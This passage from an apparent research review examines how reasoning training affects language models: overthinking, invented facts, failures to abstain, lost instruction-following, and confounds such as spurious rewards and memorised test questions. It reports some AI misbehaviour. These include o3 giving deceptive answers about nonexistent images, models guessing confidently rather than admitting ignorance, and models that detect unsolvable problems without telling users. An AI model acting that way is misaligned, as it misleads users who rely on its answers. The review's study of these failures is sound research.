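A raw correlation between answer length and error does little to show that longer reasoning causes errors, because harder questions can lead to both. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 500 tokens each and gets 95% right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 5,000 tokens each and gets 40% right. Its long answers are wrong far more often than its short ones, even if cutting the long ones off early would lower their accuracy further. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and changed direction 418% more often, but harder questions could explain both differences.

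In their "controlled" tests, Gema and colleagues told the model roughly how many tokens to use and instructed it to use all of them (for OpenAI's models, they set the effort level instead). They used the same questions at every length, so difficulty can't explain a difference in results. But an instruction to think for 16,000 tokens may itself suggest to the model that a question is harder than it looks.

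In the "natural" tests, the model decided how long to reason. Five responses to each question were collected and ranked by length, and the shortest responses to all the questions were then compared with the longest. This rules out differences between questions as an explanation for any gap in accuracy. But a response may be long because the model made a mistake early and kept searching, in which case the error would have caused the length.

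| Task | Length imposed | Length left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with numerical distractors | Claude models got worse; o3 stayed near 100%; DeepSeek-R1 was erratic | Claude models got worse; o3 stayed near 100%; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Claude models, o3-mini and R1 got worse | Mostly flat or erratic |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved overall; most others were erratic | All nine models got worse |

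For Claude on the counting task, both methods gave the same result, which is good evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. On the logic puzzles, making some models reason for longer tended to help, but when those models chose how long to reason, their longest responses were the least accurate. This is probably because the models wrote long responses when they had got into difficulty. Gema and colleagues found that in these responses the models tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions, while in the shortest ones they worked through the clues in order.

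### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

*s1* (2025) made a model reason for longer by replacing the marker that would have ended its chain of thought with the word "Wait", so that the model carried on. This raised accuracy in mathematics at first, but the gains eventually flattened out.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" well beyond that point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote 385 tokens of reasoning and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two larger distilled models and on two harder tests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists several other studies that found this pattern.

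Their explanation is that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. Think of a darts player who always aims a little to the left of the target. A slightly unsteady hand will produce more hits than a perfectly steady one, but a very unsteady hand will send darts everywhere. Ghosal and colleagues express this with two bell curves. If $d$ is the distance between the model's typical answer and the best one, $\sigma$ the spread of its answers and $\sigma_r$ the width of the target, the average reward is

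$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

When $d = 2$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the average reward is 0.072 at a spread of 0.5, rises to a peak of 0.121 at a spread of about 1.7, and falls back to 0.072 by a spread of 5. The aim never improves, so Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. If the aim is already good ($d$ no larger than $\sigma_r$), any added spread lowers the average reward.

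The model's answers did become more varied. The entropy of its final answers on GSM8K, a measure of how much they differ from one sample to the next, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. This added variation fits the fall in accuracy well, but it explains the rise less convincingly, because an arithmetic problem has a single correct number and a model that is merely less consistent won't often land on it. Some of the five-point gain probably came from the model finding real mistakes.

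Another explanation, as with medical records, is that each added step can introduce an error. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a 2026 study by Wu et al. (not the one on clinical text) that offers this explanation and finds that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. If so, a length that suits one model may be too long for its successor. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself puts more weight on limits to how much earlier text a model can attend to.

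Ghosal and colleagues suggest using the same number of tokens for many short attempts and taking the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per problem, this raised the small model's GSM8K score by 10.1 points, whereas repeatedly adding "Wait" had lowered it by 11.8. The method works because correct attempts at an arithmetic problem all give the same answer. Twenty drafts of a letter to a landlord would all differ, so the method could not choose among them.

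### Wasted reasoning and lost answers

A model that keeps reasoning after it has reached the right answer may only waste time, or it may switch to a wrong answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call the first verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking. To tell them apart, they cut off a chain of thought after each step, made the model answer immediately, and noted the first step at which its answer was right. They classed the reasoning after that step as verbose if the model's final answer was also right, and as harmful if it was wrong.

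The tests mainly used models that answer questions about images. Many questions needed no chain of thought, and reasoning often made answers worse. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, a model called DualMind-VLM scored 40.1% without reasoning and 49.7% with it. Stopping at the first correct answer every time would have given 60.9%. Reasoning therefore helped overall, but on 11.2% of the questions the model reached a correct answer and then ended with a wrong one. Faulty logic and misreadings of the image caused most of these errors, and calculation mistakes caused only a few.

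The 60.9% isn't a realistic goal, because finding the first correct answer requires already knowing it. It may also count lucky guesses, since a model that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will probably give the right option at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful cases were more common on questions without options (24%, compared with 11%), where a lucky guess is less likely. This is a reasonable reply, although questions without options may also be harder or draw longer responses.

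*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models on four groups of benchmarks by repeatedly asking for an answer at different points in the reasoning. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak. Most of the later steps changed nothing. The models with the most reasoning after the peak didn't necessarily lose the most accuracy.

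Choosing the peak after seeing the results can exaggerate the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model's real chance of a correct answer stays at 50% throughout its reasoning, and a researcher samples ten answers at each of 20 points. On average, the highest score among the 20 points will be about 79% by luck alone, so the end of the reasoning will seem about 29 percentage points worse.

On tasks that take several actions, reasoning can lead a model to fail before it takes any action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that coordinates searches and other tools. In one case, it reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without searching. In another, it did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, whereas with thinking off it had used the code tool and got it right. These are individual cases, and it is unclear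 how common they are.

### Letting a model decide when to stop

Models can't yet reliably limit their reasoning to what a question needs, which would be an obvious remedy. The 2026 survey concludes that they match effort to difficulty poorly and often write at great length about trivial problems. In Gema and colleagues' natural tests, the models could already stop reasoning at any point.

Telling models that they needn't use their whole reasoning budget had mixed effects. Longer reasoning then hurt Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 less on the grades task, and o3's results on the logic puzzles became more stable. But o3-mini and o4-mini, which had improved on those puzzles when told to use more effort, got worse with longer reasoning when the budget was optional. Gong and colleagues found that moderate reasoning, adapted to the question, worked best on questions about other people's beliefs.

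A developer can also use a rule to cut reasoning off. Caldarella and colleagues found that early stopping removed up to half of the wasted reasoning but did not reduce harmful reasoning. A rule based only on length stops a model whether it is about to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one.

In mathematics, a developer could use a checker to find where a model first reached the right answer, then train the model to stop near that point. For advice on the tenant's lease, a person or a reward model would have to judge whether 500 or 5,000 tokens of reasoning led to better advice.

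## Losses in factual reliability, abstention and instruction-following

Every problem in an ordinary mathematics training set has an answer, and the model is rewarded only for finding it. Many real requests leave out information needed to answer them. If a tenant asks how much rent to withhold but doesn't say where the apartment is, the best response is to ask for the location. Practice on problems that always have an answer could make a model less likely to do this. It could also make the model more likely to invent facts or to overlook how the user wanted the answer written.

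### Invented facts in OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's first results were encouraging. PersonQA, one of its internal tests, asks about publicly known facts about people. In the system card for o1 (a report on the safety tests that accompany a release), OpenAI (2024) gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 30% and o1 a rate of 20%. The next models did worse. OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, with a slightly different score for o1 because the model had since been updated:

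| PersonQA (%) | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 card) | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

(The last column is what remains if the other two are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be.)

OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims than o1, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation, since for every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less, but said the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research. Outsiders can't do much of that research because, as Willison noted, OpenAI seems to have shared no further details of the test.

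This is weak evidence that practice in mathematics makes models invent facts, because both o1 and o3 had reasoning training, and o1 did better than GPT-4o, which had none.

Factual errors also became less common in the next generation of reasoning models. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* reports that, on prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, with web browsing on, 12.9% of GPT-4o's factual claims contained an error, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The differences were larger without browsing. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports rates of 24.2% for o3 and 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version on FActScore, a test of biography writing. GPT-4o and the fast version of GPT-5 were both at 6% to 7%. So o3 was unusually unreliable when recalling facts unaided, but reasoning training doesn't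 necessarily cause that weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that reducing hallucinations was a focus of training, but does not show which change reduced them. The news site Aigazine reports that the share of responses containing a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

### Why a checker encourages guessing

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Most people would rather rely on the second model, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher.

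The usual checker has the same defect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a problem right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing earns more on average than abstaining if the model has any chance of being right, and the same amount if it has none.

If a wrong answer costs 1 point instead, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model does better to admit ignorance. In general, with a chance $p$ of being right and a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, the average reward for answering is

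$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is right, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". Under the ordinary reward, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so it discourages abstentions as much as errors. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the advantages are +1.98 for the right answer, +0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each error.

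Penalizing wrong answers may make "I don't know" the best response to nearly every problem early in training, when a model solves few of them. Once all eight of its responses to a problem are "I don't know", the model stops learning from that problem.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to take that risk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Using a reward model would not necessarily fix the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that a reward favoring confidence and length over accuracy also pushes a model toward detailed fabrications.

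### Questions that nobody could answer

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on 20 datasets, including questions that rest on a false premise, have no known answer or leave out essential information. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made their own unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

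Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions. Both had learned by imitating long solutions.

The evidence about training with a checker (RLVR) comes from Tulu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse during RLVR. For questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included few such questions. If they are right, abstention depends on the choice of training examples as well as on the reward.

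Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention much. Raising s1.1's token limit from 512 to 4,096 improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Results for different effort levels of o1 were mixed. The models' chains of thought often contained doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones without indicating this to the user. This makes the failure look easier to fix, because the model needs to learn to report a problem it can already detect. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

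OpenAI's o1-preview was worse than GPT-4o at recognizing when a question couldn't be answered, but the finished o1 reversed most of this loss within months. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, includes questions whose text doesn't give enough information to answer them, so the correct answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o got 97% of these right, o1-preview 63% and the finished o1 96%. On the questions that the text does answer, o1 scored 93% and GPT-4o 72%, which suggests that a model can get better at answering questions without getting worse at recognizing those it can't answer.

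### Adding problems with no solution

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models abstained before and after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward. The other three models they trained also got worse.

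The researchers then used o3-mini to alter competition problems so that they couldn't be solved. In one, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the list starts at 1, so the erased number is 7. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so a list from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fits. The model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A copy whose training included unsolvable problems replied "I don't know".

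Replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test (%) | Ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, declined | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9 | 99 |
| GSM8K, correct | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500, correct | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems), correct | 57 | 50 |

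The habit carried over to factual questions the model had never been trained on, so Shi and colleagues argue that it learned to reason about the limits of its own knowledge. But they didn't test answerable factual questions, and a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on that row. Some of the losses in mathematics may also be needless refusals. In their manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations failed to produce a valid unanswerable problem, so training may have rewarded the model for refusing some problems it could have solved.

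The proportion needed also depends on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems after training with the 10% mixture, and needed a mixture of about 30% to learn to decline them regularly.

This fix leaves some incentive to guess, because wrong answers to solvable problems are still not penalized. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, assuming a solution exists, guessing earns more reward on average unless the model assigns a probability above about 17% to the problem having no solution. This training teaches a model to detect missing information, but only a penalty for errors would teach it to decline solvable problems that are too hard for it.

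OpenAI used a similar fix for GPT-5, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't finish tasks with broken tools, missing inputs or insurmountable obstacles. When asked about images that weren't there, o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. On *AbstentionBench*, which is less like the training tasks, the model abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up only from 44%, so learning to admit one kind of problem evidently carries over only partly to others.

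Some of the weakness remains in 2026 models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On difficult factual questions in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time. It abstains far more readily than o4-mini did when it doesn't know a fact.

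### Forgetting how the user wanted the answer

Instruction-following can also suffer, as the drops in IFEval scores after imitation training suggested. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas or ending with a specified phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions in 50.7% of its responses.

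That score alone doesn't show that training did any damage, so Fu and colleagues also trained several base models on mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed every instruction (%) | Average mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Imitation of long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
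| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

Imitation did more harm than reinforcement learning, as in the earlier comparisons. But the base model followed every instruction in only 67 of the 420 responses, so it had little ability to lose. On the other three base models, no method lowered the score by more than about two points, which could be chance.

The format reward gave the model a small bonus for marking off its reasoning from its answer. It recovered most of the loss here but did almost nothing for the two mathematics base models. The reward may have worked by shortening the answer, so that less text could break a rule, without making the model attend more to its instructions.

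Reasoning length mattered too. Fu and colleagues gave a small distilled model further reinforcement learning with different limits on the length of its responses:

| Limit in training (tokens) | Followed every instruction (%) | Average mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 14.3 | 39.8 |

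The longest token limit gave no higher accuracy than the 4,000-token limit and had the lowest score for following instructions. Making the same model continue with "Wait" also lowered compliance on a fixed set of problems. Fu and colleagues think that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

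Models are worse at following instructions about their reasoning than about their answers. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open-weight models to reason in a particular language or format, or to a particular length, and none complied in more than a quarter of cases.

Direct training seems to work better than these fixes. OpenAI trained o1 on examples of conflicting instructions from developers and users. When told to act as a mathematics tutor and keep the solution secret, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's finished models also show no general loss in refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI reports a further improvement for GPT-6 Astra. But developers train models directly to refuse such requests, so these results can't rule out that training only on harmless reasoning problems would weaken refusals.

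Adding checkable instructions to the training problems, as *Tulu 3* did, may also help. The models that Fu and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model follows instructions.

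## Why general improvements are hard to credit to mathematics and code

OpenAI reduced several of these weaknesses by training its models directly on the behavior they lacked. This direct training improves the models, but it makes it harder to tell what training in mathematics and code contributed.

### Four common comparisons

Most claims about the effects of reasoning training rest on one of these comparisons:

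| Comparison | Example | What else may differ | What a higher score can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model and its predecessor | GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | Almost anything, including the base model, data and tools | The new product is better at the task |
| One model with thinking on and off | DeepSeek-V3.2 in its two modes | Length and form of the response | Reasoning before answering helps this model |
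| A distilled model and its base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Every subject in the teacher's examples, and the teacher's style | Imitating those examples helps |
| A controlled run in one subject | Qwen3-14B-Base before and after practice in mathematics | Answer format, and anything that almost any training would change | Training on that subject helps this base model |

Comparisons between distilled models and their base models are easy to misread. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training its distilled models on about 805,000 examples, including 178,000 general ones such as creative writing and role-play. If the distilled 7B model writes a better letter than its base model, the general examples are an obvious explanation.

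### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1 scores 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval and 6.8 points higher on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-AI built both from the same base model, so it would be natural to credit R1's reasoning training. But the company also published scores for the versions it made along the way:

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
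| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on a few thousand edited chains of thought | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Base model trained on the 805,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on checkable problems and, near the end, general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |
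| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat training | 39.2 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

Human preferences influenced training as early as Dev1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains of thought in a conversational style, and a language model used these as a guide for rewriting more. Writing tasks and general questions were added with Dev3. Some of those examples demonstrated how to think about a writing task. In one, the model has to write a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", and in its chain of thought it chooses an underwater setting, considers rhyme schemes and plans the twist. Rewards based on preferences were added only in the final 400 steps.

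The step from Dev1 to Dev2 gives the best evidence of what practice on checkable problems does. It raised the AIME score by 15 points. On the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8, leaving Dev2 well behind DeepSeek-V3 on both. R1 overtook V3 only after the last stage, which added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-AI concludes that training focused on reasoning had limited influence on these tests.

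The last stage also included 1,300 steps on checkable problems before the preference rewards began, and the table has no scores from that point. Those steps could have contributed, though the Dev2 result makes a large contribution unlikely.

The reward model may also have favored what the tests measure, because DeepSeek-V3 labeled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. But people liked R1's responses too. In January 2025, R1 tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous models.

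R1-Zero is closer to a pure test because it was trained without examples of good writing or preference rewards. It scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on AIME but did much worse in conversation. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, which could have hidden some improvement in their content. The comparison doesn't show that R1-Zero's training made it worse at conversation, because V3 had ordinary chat training and the table gives no score for the base model.

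### Pretraining, computation and tools

Many new products start from a newer base model whose pretraining may already have included a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek-AI says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining of R1's base model, but the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model was trained on a substantial amount of worked reasoning, which the company thinks helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

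Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that two base models with the same score can respond very differently to the same practice, depending on their earlier training. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Two of these copies each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

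A model may also do better by computing more for each answer. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek-AI doubled the response limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Taking the most common of several answers raised the model's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% without changing its weights. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of computation or report their scores at several amounts.

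Tools also make it hard to tell whether training caused an improvement. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use a search engine or calculator, but many later products can. In the forecasting test by Wang and colleagues, search improved the models' scores without any further training. A newer model may give a tenant better advice about housing law because it found a better web page.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

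A controlled run avoids most of these problems, but its result can still be misleading. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with several different rewards. (This is not the group that introduced GRPO.) It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
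| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

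Rewarding wrong answers also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random and wrong rewards mostly left Llama and OLMo models no better, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something unusual in how Qwen approached the problems. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses included Python code. The model couldn't run this code and had to predict its output. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.)

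Training Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards eventually raised the share of its responses with code to 95.6%. Without that training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. This fits the idea that training changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, using code more often happened to help on the test.

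Random rewards don't favor code, so the preference for it must have another source. Shao and colleagues suggest clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already does most often. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

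### Questions the model has already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen's pretraining data included many of the test questions. They gave models only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power and gave the correct answer, 7.

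This table shows how often models completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Model (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorized parts of the older tests. To see what happens without memorized questions, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

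Wu and colleagues conclude that memory, not mathematical ability, explains the gains from random rewards. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it used long arithmetic expressions, which are unlike competition problems. A strategy that helps with a geometry question might not help with a ten-step calculation. They also found that part of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since the base model did much better without the chat template.

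Later studies disagree about the cause:

- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization on MATH-500, but also a small gain on LiveMathBench that didn't look like memory. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, perhaps because training made the structure of the solutions more consistent.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong responses that could earn a reward by chance.
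- Mao and colleagues saw gains on synthetic problems, which their models can't have memorized. They compared an OLMo-2 copy from the end of its main pretraining with one that had then read 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. When both learned from the later copy's responses, with identical random rewards, the later copy gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9.

Results from random rewards vary so much that a single run is weak evidence. When Mao and colleagues used the earlier copy's responses instead, one run took the later copy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

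*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues say in the February 2026 version of their abstract that the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

DeepSeek-AI tried to keep test questions out of its training data by removing any text that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledges that the filter can't catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

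### What this means for studies of transfer

Most of the controlled studies of transfer used Qwen models, including those by Huan, Yin and Yang and their colleagues. This weakens some negative results as well as some positive ones. If a model's mathematics score rises because it uses more code or reproduces memorized test answers, it may have learned nothing that would help with other tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord. If its letters don't improve, that is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't transfer.

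If a model improves in other domains after training on mathematics, the mathematics may not be the cause, because almost any training might have helped. To check, researchers can train another copy of the model on the same problems with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when rewarded for correct answers and 21.4 points when rewarded at random, so 7.7 points depended on rewarding correct answers. Researchers need more than one control run because the results vary so much.

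Random rewards don't always have a large effect on Qwen. They barely helped the Qwen2.5 model in Jiang and colleagues' study of open-ended requests. Qwen3, which several of the later studies used, may also respond differently from Qwen2.5.

Testing a second model family also helps, but it may not be conclusive, because Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma changed in opposite directions after the same training.

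### Why scores rise together

Models that are better at mathematics often do better on other tests too. This could be because the tests draw on a shared reasoning skill, but it could also be because developers usually improve several things at once. If a school hires a new mathematics teacher and a new writing teacher, results in both subjects may rise even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

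DeepSeek-AI's published scores show that a correlation between models can be misleading. The correlation between AIME 2024 and Arena-Hard scores is 0.94 across five finished models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1), but −0.02 across the five versions from R1-Zero to R1. R1-Zero is nearly as good as R1 at mathematics but scores almost 39 points lower on Arena-Hard. Dev1, an intermediate version, is the weakest of the five at mathematics but has the second-highest Arena-Hard score.

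Five models are too few for a reliable estimate of either correlation. But the versions of R1 show that one model's conversation score can change a lot while its mathematics score hardly changes. A correlation between finished models can help predict how a new model will do on an unfamiliar test, but developers can't use it to determine whether another month of training on mathematics problems would make the model write better letters.

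### An experiment that could isolate the effect

A decisive experiment would start with one large base model and briefly teach it to answer ordinary requests in the required formats. This would prevent a model from gaining just by learning to give a usable answer. Researchers would then make four copies:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Mathematics and code | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
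| Random rewards | The same problems, with rewards unrelated to the answers |
| Open-ended work | Reinforcement learning on writing and advice, with a reward for the whole response |

The trained copies should use the same amount of computation, and the researchers should repeat each run at least three times. They should also repeat the whole experiment with a base model from another family.

The tests should include new requests for letters, legal advice and medical advice. Experts should compare the responses without knowing which copy of the model wrote each one. All copies should have the same token limits and no tools. If one copy's true win rate were 55%, researchers would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%.

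If the mathematics copy wrote better letters than both the baseline and the random-reward copy, this would be good evidence that learning to get correct answers had improved its writing. If the random-reward copy did just as well, any improvement couldn't be attributed to the correctness of the answers. The open-ended copy would show how much the model could have gained from direct practice.

Practice in mathematics might also help a model learn other skills faster without immediately improving the letters it writes. The researchers could test this by giving all four copies the same training in writing afterward and comparing them again.

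The controlled studies described so far mostly used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A large company could afford to run the experiment at R1's scale. DeepSeek-AI estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Training three copies of each of two base models, and repeating each training run three times, would take 18 runs and cost about $3.6 million, not counting the base models or the expert graders. Running the experiment on a current frontier model could cost much more.

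But a company may have little commercial reason to run or publish such a test. It needs to know which mixture of training makes the best product, and it can learn much of this from smaller experiments without isolating the effect of mathematics. Publishing the full results would also give competitors useful information about its data and methods.

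## Transfer of training in human studies

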